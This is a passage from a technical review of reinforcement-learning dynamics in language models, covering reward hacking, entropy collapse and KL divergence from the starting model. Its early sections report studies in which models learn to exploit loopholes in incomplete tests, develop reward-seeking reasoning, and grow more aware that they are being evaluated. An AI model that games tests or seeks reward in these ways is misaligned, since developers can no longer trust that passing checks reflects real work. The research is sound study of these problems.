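Beigi and colleagues looked for a change inside the model that precedes visible hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with incomplete tests that had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of programs, which pass these tests but fail the complete ones. They asked it whether each program solves the problem, whether the tests will accept it and what explains the difference. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of programs on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

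The score reached 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before hacking reached its 25% threshold at about step 164. This lead depends on the chosen score, ranging from more than 60 steps for a score of 0.15 to within about 20 steps for 0.55. Of the three abilities, judging correctness appeared first at step 27, followed by predicting the tests at step 47 and explaining the loophole at step 103.

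A probe is only useful if it adds information beyond the current hacking rate. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints by current hacking rate and probe score. Among checkpoints with less than 5% hacking, the average rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low scores and 37% for those with high scores. But "less than 5%" includes both 0.1% and 4%, so the probe may only be picking out checkpoints where hacking was already more common. Under logistic growth, a run that goes from 4% to 37% in 20 steps would go from 0.1% to only 1.4% in the same time. Comparing log-odds, or using much narrower groups, would be a fairer test.

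In another experiment, the researchers replaced the flawed reward with a correct one at about step 180. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the probe score hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. They attribute the faster rise to knowledge of the loopholes that survived training with the correct reward. But hacking started at 3% the second time, whereas the first time it started far lower and spent most of the rise at very low rates. Selection from a higher initial frequency could explain much of the difference. A fair comparison would use only the time hacking took to go from 3% to 25% in the first rise.

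Beigi and colleagues also closed two of the three loopholes partway through training. Hacking moved to the remaining one, which came to account for 85% to 91% of all hacks. Selection would produce this shift if the model was already using all three to some extent. The model's ability to explain the remaining loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole did. Ordinary frequency curves would not show this earlier rise, because they track only what the model does.

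### Runs that level off

Hacking does not always take over completely. It leveled off near 65% in the main run by Beigi and colleagues. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment with 5% hacks in the fine-tuning data, it leveled off at about 19% in one model and 40% in another. With 10% or 20% hacks in the data, the same two models ended between 45% and 52%.

Equal rewards, like a KL penalty, can keep a behavior's frequency below 100%. In Countdown-Code, a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward because both pass the tests. Once nearly all rollouts pass, their advantages are close to zero and the mix stops changing. Under the replicator equation, the final ratio of hacks to correct answers is the same as the initial ratio. Under gradient ascent, whichever was more common on a prompt at the start comes to dominate on that prompt, so the overall hack rate reflects the share of prompts where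 hacks were initially more common.

Both versions predict that more hacks in the fine-tuning data lead to a higher plateau, as happened in these two models. Measuring the hack rate for each prompt would distinguish the versions, since gradient ascent predicts rates near 0% or 100% and the replicator equation predicts intermediate rates. The third model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended near 80% regardless of the share of hacks in its fine-tuning data, so its plateau must have another cause.

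### Faithful work against hacking

Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, uses a toy model to study when a good starting point can prevent hacking. The policy chooses among three actions. Faithful work succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Hacking always earns a reward of 1, and the third action earns less than both. The toy model assumes a single task, fixed rewards and plain gradient ascent on logits.

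Under the replicator equation, hacking would gain on faithful work from the start. Under gradient ascent, a more common behavior can pull ahead of a better one for a while, as with the answer formats in *Echo Chamber*. Suppose faithful work starts at 10%, hacking starts at 5%, and the third action earns nothing. The average reward is then 0.13. The logit of faithful work rises at a rate of 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.067 and the logit of hacking at 0.05 × 0.87 = 0.044, so faithful work pulls ahead at first.

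As faithful work takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the advantage of faithful work approaches zero, while hacking still has an advantage of 0.2. Hacking therefore gains on faithful work, although if it is at 1% by then, it gains about 50 times more slowly than under the replicator equation. In this model, a favorable start only postpones hacking, but the delay may be longer than the training run.

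In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, the policy sometimes samples hacks early by chance and training then continues to reinforce them, even from a start that looks safe. Developers who want to be confident of avoiding hacking would therefore need a lower initial frequency of hacks than the exact equations suggest.

The argument assumes that rewards are fixed. If training raised the success rate of faithful work from 80% to 95%, the advantage of hacking would shrink from 0.2 to 0.05. If the rate reached 100%, only hacking's own frequency could still favor it. The toy model also leaves out transfer between tasks, which SimHack found important and which could favor or disfavor hacking.

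Geodesic extends the model to motives. Suppose one motive is to help the user, another is to obtain reward, and both lead to the same actions during training. They then earn the same reward, so whichever is more common at the start becomes dominant. Runs with different dominant motives have identical training curves, so a log of behavior frequencies would not distinguish them. They differ only in new situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

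### Selection for reward-seeking

The *behavioral selection model* applies the same idea to patterns of reasoning. As *Physics of RL* summarizes it, a pattern that correlates with high reward becomes more common during RL. The post applies this to reward-seeking, in which a language model habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts accordingly. A language model can earn high reward without doing this, or even knowing what a reward is.

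Changes in such patterns are known mostly from measurements at the start and end of training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness, in which a model's reasoning mentions that it may be taking a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. With adjusted speeds, all three growth laws can match both numbers, but halfway through the run they predict 6.8%, 4.9% and 3.8%.

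*Physics of RL* divides rollouts into those with reward-seeking reasoning and those without. Each type has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and the model gets more practice at the more common type. If reward-seeking rollouts succeed more often, their share grows roughly as the replicator equation describes. But both types can eventually reach perfect success, and then neither has an advantage.

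As a result, reward-seeking takes over only if it becomes common before the other type of reasoning catches up. The initial frequency of the better behavior can therefore determine whether it takes over at all, whereas in the simple replicator equation it affects only how long that takes.

The post's main hypothesis is that more varied training favors reward-seeking. Practice in one environment also helps in others. Suppose each additional environment contributes a fraction c of the effect of direct practice. With N environments, the total effect is 1 + (N − 1)c times that of one environment. If c is 0.05 for reward-seeking and 0.01 for task-specific skills, training in 101 environments multiplies the effect on reward-seeking by six and the effect on task-specific skills by only two. In the post's calculations, more environments can offset a lower initial frequency of reward-seeking, and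 the boundary is nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

The result depends on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and transferring at least as well as other skills. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help reward-seeking rollouts, which the post describes as unrealistic. One reader objected that reasoning about reward has a disadvantage of its own, so it may not help overall if it relies on the same task-specific skills anyway. Another point from the discussion is that arithmetic also transfers widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking, so varied training could just as well favor general skills like arithmetic.

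The post proposes testing these assumptions one at a time in small language models. Researchers would first fine-tune a model so that reward-seeking is common enough to study and gives a known advantage. They would then train it in single environments, check whether the growth curves are S-shaped and measure how much each skill carries over to the others. Finally, they would train on increasingly large sets of environments to see whether this lets reward-seeking win from a lower initial frequency.

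## Policy entropy and why it falls

In a typical RLVR run, token entropy drops quickly while accuracy rises, then stays low for the rest of training, a pattern called *entropy collapse*. Under the replicator equation, behavior-level entropy falls when common behaviors earn the most reward. The same calculation applied to tokens explains the direction of most published curves, but it fails in some experiments with clipping and random rewards. Token entropy also doesn't reliably show whether a model is losing strategies.

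### How researchers log it

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates entropy on a random batch of training prompts. Like *No Free Lunch* (2025), it averages within each response and then over prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) instead pools the tokens of all sampled responses and averages over them. If one response has 100 tokens averaging 0.5 nats of entropy and another has 900 tokens averaging 0.1, averaging within each response first gives 0.30 nats, while pooling gives 0.14. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* also finds that entropy values from training prompts carry over well to test prompts.

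In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) sample at temperature 1 without excluding unlikely tokens, so the rollouts come from the model's own distribution. They also measure how uncertain the model is about the tokens in the prompt. This prompt entropy also falls during training, and more so on competition math, which resembles the training data, than on instruction-following prompts.

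Papers can report different starting entropies for the same model. Jin and colleagues measured 0.37 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 math problems. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* gives about 0.25 for the same model and dataset. The two groups used different length limits and may have averaged entropy differently, so entropy comparisons are safest within one setup.

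### A typical run

In the run that starts at about 0.25 nats, GRPO samples 8 responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Entropy falls sharply within the first 50 steps and soon approaches zero. The starting value is already low, equal to the entropy of a choice among e^0.25 ≈ 1.28 equally likely tokens, so the model's next-token distribution is, on average, concentrated on very few tokens even before RL.

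Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model for 2,400 gradient steps. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

### Predicting accuracy from entropy

Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between validation accuracy R and token entropy H with

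$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The fit held for math and coding tasks in runs without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. GRPO and two other algorithms with different advantage estimates gave the same curve. In the Qwen2.5 family, a and b changed smoothly with model size. When entropy reaches zero, the formula gives a ceiling of R = b − a.

Between 0.25 and 0 nats, the exponential is hard to tell from a straight line, since the two differ by at most about 3% of the total gain. The fit therefore mainly means that accuracy and entropy approach their final values at about the same pace. Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together would give a similar fit, whether or not one causes the other.

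As a stricter test, Cui and colleagues estimated a and b from the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used them to predict performance over the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points for math and 1.2 for coding. They caution that the relationship may not be universal, because other groups saw different entropy curves with other models or with training data from outside the policy.

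A shift from wrong to correct responses can by itself make average entropy fall linearly as accuracy rises. Suppose correct responses have an average token entropy of 0.1 nats and wrong ones 0.3. As accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.26 to 0.14, although neither kind of response has changed. Data from Jin and colleagues suggest that this shift explains part but not all of the fall in entropy. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct responses a higher probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, the gap had narrowed and the probabilities of both kinds had risen. A shift from one kind to the other cannot explain the rise within each kind.

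### Why rewarding common responses lowers entropy

To explain the fall, Cui and colleagues calculate how one update changes entropy. Take a single choice among options a with probabilities p_a and logits z_a. A small change in the logits changes the entropy by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a p_a\,(\ln p_a+H)\,\Delta z_a$$

The average of ln p_a is −H, so the bracket is the deviation of ln p_a from its average. The sum is therefore a covariance:

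$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\;\Delta z)$$

Entropy falls if the update raises the logits of options that were already likely. The natural gradient with learning rate η changes each logit by η times the advantage, so Δz_a = η(r_a − r̄). Subtracting the constant r̄ does not affect a covariance, which gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\;r)$$

With η as the time step, this is the rate the replicator equation gives for behavior-level entropy, because natural gradient ascent yields that equation. Under the plain gradient, the logit change has an extra factor p_a, so the covariance is between ln p and p(r − r̄).

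For example, a policy that gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Only one response is correct and earns a reward of 1. The table shows the initial rate of change of entropy when that response is A, B or C.

| Correct response | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | −0.232 | −0.081 |
| B (30%) | +0.092 | +0.057 |
| C (10%) | +0.140 | +0.024 |

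For A, the covariance is 0.6 × (ln 0.6 + 0.90) ≈ 0.23, so entropy falls. A step with η = 0.1 should lower it by 0.023, and the exact decrease is 0.024. For C, the covariance is 0.1 × (ln 0.1 + 0.90) ≈ −0.14, so entropy rises. In general, rewarding one response lowers entropy only if its probability is above e^(−H), which is 41% here.

If C is the correct response, entropy rises only until C's probability reaches 35%, where it peaks at 1.06 nats, then falls to zero as C's probability approaches 100%. The rise is also slow under the plain gradient, because C appears in few rollouts. Rewarding A lowers entropy 3.4 times as fast as rewarding C raises it, compared with 1.7 times under the replicator equation. If half the prompts in a run rewarded a response like A and half rewarded one like C, average entropy would therefore fall from the start.

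### Checking the covariance in real runs

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using each batch of rollouts for a single update, and treated whole responses as the options. The covariance was large at first and then settled at a low positive value. The rate at which entropy fell followed a similar curve. The experiment compares only the shapes of the two curves, although the abstract describes the match as exact. They also divided the log-probability of each response by its length, a step that isn't in the theorem. The result supports the predicted direction and timing of the entropy change better than its predicted size.

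The covariance was higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. The selection model predicts this, because on an easy prompt the common responses are usually correct, while on a hard prompt a correct response is often rare.

Cui and colleagues also measured how far each token's log-probability and advantage were from their batch averages, and multiplied the two differences. At the first training step, this product averaged 0.003 over all tokens, but 0.152 over the half with the highest values, so the other half must have averaged about −0.146. The net pressure on entropy was small because two large, opposing effects nearly canceled.

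A few tokens can shift this balance because their covariance is so high. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65, nearly two thousand times the overall mean. To test whether such tokens drive the collapse, Cui and colleagues penalized changes to the 0.2% of tokens with the highest covariance in the 7-billion-parameter model, and to 0.02% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Once entropy under ordinary GRPO had leveled off, entropy with the penalty was more than ten times as high. In Jin and colleagues' setup, ordinary GRPO ended at 0.018 nats. Removing a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages from the updates raised this to 0.058, and a method that removed only high-covariance tokens ended at 0.209. Weakening positive updates at random thus slows the fall somewhat, but choosing tokens by covariance seems to work much better.

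*Entropy flow* is the sum of individual tokens' estimated effects on entropy. Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while rewarding a rare token or penalizing a common one raises it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* computes entropy flow at every step of its GRPO runs. The flow was strongly negative during the first 50 steps, then approached zero as entropy leveled off.

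The paper tests this account by rescaling the updates so that the two sides cancel. For example, if the entropy-lowering tokens have a total effect of 3 and the entropy-raising tokens a total effect of 1, it multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so both totals become 1.5. This kept entropy steadier than the other methods in the comparison, so the estimate does identify tokens that change entropy. But saying that the lowering effects outweigh the raising effects only restates that entropy falls. The covariance offers a reason for the fall: correct responses consist mostly of tokens the model already considers likely.

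### Clipping and reused rollouts

The covariance formula assumes that the model uses fresh rollouts for every update and that nothing limits how far token probabilities can change. Many GRPO runs take several updates on the same rollouts and clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability, usually at 0.8 and 1.2. A rewarded token with a probability of 1% stops receiving updates once it passes 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The upper limit therefore holds back rare tokens that earn reward, which would otherwise raise entropy. The lower limit keeps the probabilities of rare tokens from falling too fast.

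Jin and colleagues varied the two limits separately. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 0.37 nats.

| Allowed range of the ratio | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.80 to 1.20 (default) | 0.018 |
| 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 |
| 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 |
| 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 |
| No limits | 0.067 |

Slightly raising the upper clipping limit made entropy rise instead of collapse. But clipping cannot be the only cause of the fall. With one update per batch, clipping has no effect because the old and new probabilities are the same when the optimizer computes the gradient, yet entropy still fell to 0.118 in such a run by Jin and colleagues. It fell to 0.023 with two updates per batch and 0.018 with four. With the higher upper limit, more updates made entropy rise faster, so reusing rollouts amplifies whichever trend is already present.

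Repeating the same prompts also lowers entropy. With one update per batch, training on 616 randomly chosen problems ended with an entropy of 0.029, compared with 0.118 for training on all 17,000. If both runs had the same number of steps, each problem in the small set came up about 28 times as often, so selection had more chances to narrow the responses to it.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the covariance formula. Jin and colleagues trained one model without tokens with negative advantages and another without tokens with positive advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats in the first model and at 0.884 in the second, more than twice the starting value. They conclude that positive advantages cause entropy collapse, because the model samples common tokens more often and so reinforces them more often.

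That explanation is incomplete. The model does sample common tokens more often, but each sample raises their logits less. If the advantage is the same for every token, the two effects cancel on average. For the same reason, raising correct responses and lowering wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on any one prompt with rewards of 0 and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\ln\pi\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla\ln\pi\big]$$

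The formula therefore predicts the same sign of entropy change for both runs on a given prompt. The opposite results must come from something the formula leaves out, such as sampling noise, large steps, reused rollouts with clipping, or differences in how the two runs weight easy and hard prompts.

### Random rewards

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on math problems and decided each reward by a fair coin toss. This makes the advantage unrelated to probability, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant. Instead, entropy fell steadily in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any step.

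The covariance formula includes only effects proportional to the step size. Under random rewards, these average to zero, leaving effects proportional to the square of the step size. Suppose random updates push the log-odds of a choice between two tokens up or down by 1 with equal chance. If both tokens start at 50%, either push makes the choice less even, and entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. If they start at 95% and 5%, one push lowers entropy from 0.20 to 0.09 and the other raises it to 0.38, so entropy rises on average, to 0.24.

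Chen and colleagues show that, for small steps, random updates lower the expected entropy if the more likely of two options has a probability below 82.4%, and raise it otherwise. Language models assign nearly all the probability to one token at many positions, so without clipping, random updates could plausibly raise entropy. Clipping counteracts this increase by limiting how much the probability of rare tokens can rise.

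### Accuracy can rise without entropy falling

When Chen and colleagues trained models without clipping, accuracy often improved while entropy rose. One of these models, a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters, went from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. Around step 150 its gradients grew out of control and its accuracy dropped sharply. In another run, on harder problems, a low-entropy policy ended up with poor results. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy does not determine accuracy.

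Jin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with correct rewards. They added an entropy bonus whose weight increased whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus. Across 19 versions of the training method, average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 20% before training to between 42% and 46%, while final entropy varied by a factor of about 60, from 0.015 to 0.884 nats.

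They also report rank correlations between entropy and accuracy, which would all be −1 if accuracy always rose as entropy fell. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, but +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark, +0.42 on AIME 2024, and between −0.15 and +0.09 on the other four math benchmarks.

These numbers don't directly contradict the exponential fit. The final results of the 19 versions give a correlation of about −0.86 on LiveCodeBench, close to the reported value, so Jin and colleagues probably compared finished models from different training methods. Cui and colleagues followed single runs with nothing to keep entropy from falling. Entropy can predict accuracy well within such a run, even though a different method can reach the same accuracy at a much higher entropy. The ceiling b − a therefore applies to a training method rather than to the model. When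 Cui and colleagues penalized changes to high-covariance tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model reached an average score of 52.2, compared with 45.8 under ordinary GRPO.

### Wording and strategies

Token entropy hardly depends on how many strategies a model uses to solve a problem, so entropy collapse does not by itself show that the model has lost most of them. At 0.25 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a total entropy of 250 nats. A choice among three equally common strategies contributes at most ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats. If two of the strategies disappear and the wording within each is equally varied, token entropy falls from 0.250 to 0.249, which is too small a change to notice on a plot.

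Conversely, a policy can still use different strategies after a large fall in entropy. At 0.018 nats per token, the same response still has a total entropy of 18 nats, many times what a choice among three strategies requires. More predictable wording alone could account for the entire fall, as in the toy policy that stopped using synonyms in its derivations.

Jin and colleagues found that entropy correlated strongly with the variety of short word sequences in the responses (average rank correlation 0.88), which confirms that text becomes more uniform as entropy falls. This measure doesn't show whether the solution methods also became more uniform, because two solutions can use the same method and share few phrases.

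Their pass@64 scores are slightly more informative, because solving a hard problem in one of 64 attempts often requires some variety. With one update per batch, entropy fell by about two thirds, but average pass@64 on the math benchmarks rose from 68% to 74%. With four updates per batch, entropy fell by 95% and pass@64 still rose, to 71%. On the two benchmarks outside math, pass@64 fell from 55% to 53% with one update per batch and to 52% with four. Even these scores are only indirect evidence of variety, because pass@k measures whether the model reaches a correct answer, not how many different methods it uses.

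Counting strategies directly can reveal a real loss of diversity. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposes research ideas and receives rewards based on the results of running them. At epoch 68, 119 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two common ideas. The behavior-level entropy was therefore at most 1.05 nats, compared with 4.85 if all the ideas had been different. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often, and the model converged on ideas that were simple to implement. This looks like ordinary selection against complicated ideas because they fail more often.

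Higher accuracy requires some loss of variety. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separates this required loss from any further loss by calculating the highest entropy that a policy with a given accuracy could have. Suppose a problem has three correct methods and seven wrong ones, and the policy initially uses all ten equally often. Accuracy is 30% and behavior-level entropy is 2.30 nats. At 90% accuracy, the maximum is 1.51 nats, with the correct methods still equally common. If the policy uses only one of the correct methods, entropy is at most 0.52 nats, so at least 0.99 nats of the loss was not needed to reach that accuracy. The paper applied this measure to Qwen3-8B during supervised fine-tuning on games. In most cases, variety fell early and by more than the gain in accuracy required. Researchers could use the same measure in RL if they label the strategies in their rollouts.

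### When strategies disappear

A strategy that earns less than the others disappears under any form of selection. The harder case is that of several equally good strategies. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyze it with a replicator equation in which each response has a score φ that depends on the training algorithm. With an entropy bonus of weight ε, the ratio of two responses changes as

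$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\varphi_i-\varphi_j-\varepsilon\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

The last term pushes the two responses toward equal probability. When ε is close to zero, the outcome depends on the scores, which differ between algorithms even if both responses are correct.

| Algorithm | What happens to two correct responses |
|---|---|
| GRPO | They keep their ratio, apart from sampling noise |
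| STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers | The more common one takes over |
| DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses | They become equally common |

The result for GRPO assumes the natural gradient. With plain gradient ascent on logits, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors gains share relative to the other, so ordinary GRPO may behave more like STaR does in this analysis. The two still differ near the end of training. If two correct strategies have shares of 60% and 30%, for an accuracy of 90%, their log-ratio grows at a rate of 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.33 under STaR and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 under the plain gradient. As accuracy approaches 100%, advantages vanish and the log-ratio stops growing under the plain gradient, but it keeps growing under STaR.

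The prediction for STaR also depends on treating it as a continuous process. If each round of fine-tuning made the model reproduce its retained correct answers exactly, two equally accurate strategies would stay in the same ratio. Real fine-tuning falls somewhere between these cases.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model sampling noise as genetic drift, which leaves each behavior's share unchanged on average and can only lower the expected behavior-level entropy. In Chen and colleagues' analysis of random rewards, the noise acts on logits, so the average share of a rare option can rise. In the earlier example of two tokens at 95% and 5%, the noise raises the rarer token's average share to 7.2%. Researchers could compare the two accounts by training on random rewards many times without clipping, labeling the strategies in the rollouts, and checking whether a rare strategy's average share stays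 constant or rises.

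## Distance from the starting model

Researchers watch KL from the starting model during training because, as Lambert notes, a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. A small value is harder to interpret, because one behavior can go from rare to almost universal without raising KL much.

### Estimating KL from samples

Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses full next-token distributions. According to *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), it adds negligible computation because training already runs the policy over the same text. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, r − ln r − 1, which needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. This estimator's accuracy depends on how far apart the models are. The table shows the standard deviation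 of a single-sample estimate when the model chooses between two tokens.

| Change in a token's probability | True KL (nats) | Noise of the simple log-ratio | Noise of r − ln r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.0007 |
| 1% to 99% | 4.5 | 0.9 | 8.9 |

The *DeepSeekMath* estimator is about 150 times less noisy for the small change and ten times noisier for the large one. For the large change, a batch of 64 samples has a 53% chance of missing the token that became rare. When the batch misses it, the estimate is 3.6 nats, which is a fifth too low.

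An estimator that measures KL correctly can still fail as a penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) describes a naive penalty that does not restrain KL at all. For example, if a program treats the sampled tokens as fixed and differentiates the average log-ratio, the resulting gradient is zero on average. Differentiating the *DeepSeekMath* estimator in the same way gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖πₜ), although the estimator measures KL(πₜ‖π₀), so a run can log one direction while penalizing the other.

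### What each direction measures

The two directions of KL can differ widely once a behavior has nearly taken over. If a behavior grows from 1% to 99%, both are 4.50 nats. If it continues to 99.99%, KL(πₜ‖π₀) rises only to 4.60, because the behavior was already near 100%. KL(π₀‖πₜ) roughly doubles to 9.06, because all the other behaviors together have become another hundred times rarer. KL(πₜ‖π₀) is therefore better suited to checking whether RL found a behavior that was unlikely at the start, and KL(π₀‖πₜ) to checking what the model has lost.

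The two directions of KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model are nearly equal when the change is small. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems and got about the same reward for a given KL whichever direction they penalized. They speculate that the choice of direction may matter in long runs.

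Papers differ in which direction of the KL divergence they call "forward" and which they call "reverse". Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, call KL(π₀‖πₜ) the forward KL. Sabbaghi and colleagues use that name for KL(πₜ‖π₀), as does *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026).

### Why published values rarely compare

Papers differ in which direction of KL they report, whether they report it per token or per response, and whether training includes a KL penalty. They also differ in the kind of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a learned reward, while *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiable rewards.

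| Study | Direction | Unit | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | KL(πₜ‖π₀) | Response | None in most runs |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | KL(π₀‖πₜ) | Not stated | None |
| Chen and colleagues | KL(π₀‖πₜ) | Not stated | 0.05 |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | KL(πₜ‖π₀) | Token | None during later fine-tuning |

One value from Chen and colleagues exceeds 1,000. It must refer to whole responses, because an average above 12 nats per token would mean the trained model predicted the starting model's text worse than random guessing.

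The measured KL also depends on the prompts and on which model wrote the text. A model may change by 10 nats on the task it trained on and by 0.1 nats on unrelated questions. The KL values at each position add up to the KL of the whole response only if the text comes from the model listed first in the formula. *Features as Rewards* (2026) accordingly computes KL(πₜ‖π₀) on the trained policy's text and KL(π₀‖πₜ) on the starting model's.

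### KL and forgetting

Models often lose earlier abilities when they learn a new task, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The example answers for math came from DeepSeek R1, and those for chemistry came from GPT-4o.

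One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared RL and SFT at the same performance on the new task. RL barely changed the language model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, while SFT lowered them, with the largest drop after math training.

The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting. They took a small image classifier that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic curve in KL(π₀‖πₜ), measured on the digit task, fitted the results with R² = 0.96. KL(πₜ‖π₀) did almost as well, with 0.93, while measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58. For language models, the fit with KL(π₀‖πₜ) had an R² of 0.71. The evidence therefore favors KL over weight change much more clearly than it favors one direction of KL over the other.

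Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and the Countdown number game. They too found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, usually even without the KL penalty. But across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π₀‖πₜ) and forgetting was only 0.52. Squaring this gives an R² of about 0.27, compared with the earlier 0.71.

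The next table gives their results for the two smallest models. Each cell shows the KL, followed by the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT on a larger model's answers | SFT on the model's own correct answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 61.1; 26.2 | 52.4; 6.9 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 48.4; 28.9 | 39.3; 34.6 | 4.1; 0.3 |
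| Llama 1B, Countdown | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 796.7; 25.3 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 47.8; 6.2 | 25.0; 3.0 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 9.2; 11.9 | 3.0; 14.0 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 846.6; 29.5 | 896.1; 19.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

Recalculating the correlation from these 18 pairs also gives 0.52. Within each task, the correlation is higher, at 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and Countdown, so the overall figure is low mostly because the scale of KL differs between tasks. KL after SFT on Countdown is in the hundreds, yet the models forgot about as much as they did after other tasks with far smaller KL.

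Even within a task, KL mainly separates GRPO from SFT. The model with the larger KL forgot more in only two of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT. Chen and colleagues also had just six models per task and estimated each KL from 100 examples, while Shenfeld and colleagues had about 500 runs for each training method in the image experiment, counting measurements taken partway through training. In both papers, RL usually moved the model less from its starting point and caused less forgetting than SFT. Neither paper shows that a given KL predicts the same amount of forgetting on different tasks.

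### Why training on a model's own outputs keeps it close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small KL of RL to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from responses it has just generated. They tested this on the chemistry questions with two on-policy methods and two that used fixed answers. One method of each kind also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL than the fixed-answer methods, so learning from wrong answers did not explain the difference.

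Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little or no forgetting even when the model generated new training answers only at the start of each pass through the data.

The theoretical argument concerns the set S of all correct responses. Among policies that always answer correctly, the one with the smallest KL(π‖π₀) keeps the starting model's probabilities within S and rescales them to add up to 1. Its KL is

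$$\min_{\pi(S)=1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=-\ln \pi_0(S)$$

The replicator equation also converges to this policy if all correct responses earn the same reward. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest fully correct policy if each step fits the model completely to its own current correct answers. The proof also requires the set of possible policies to have a geometric property that, as they acknowledge, neural networks generally lack.

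The paper extends the result to incomplete steps, as long as the sum of the errors is finite. This extension cannot hold in general, because one large early error can change the ratio between the probabilities of two correct methods, and later steps without errors would preserve the changed ratio. Plain gradient ascent changes such ratios. In the earlier example with two correct methods at 2% and 1%, it ended at a KL of 3.9 nats, above the minimum of 3.5.

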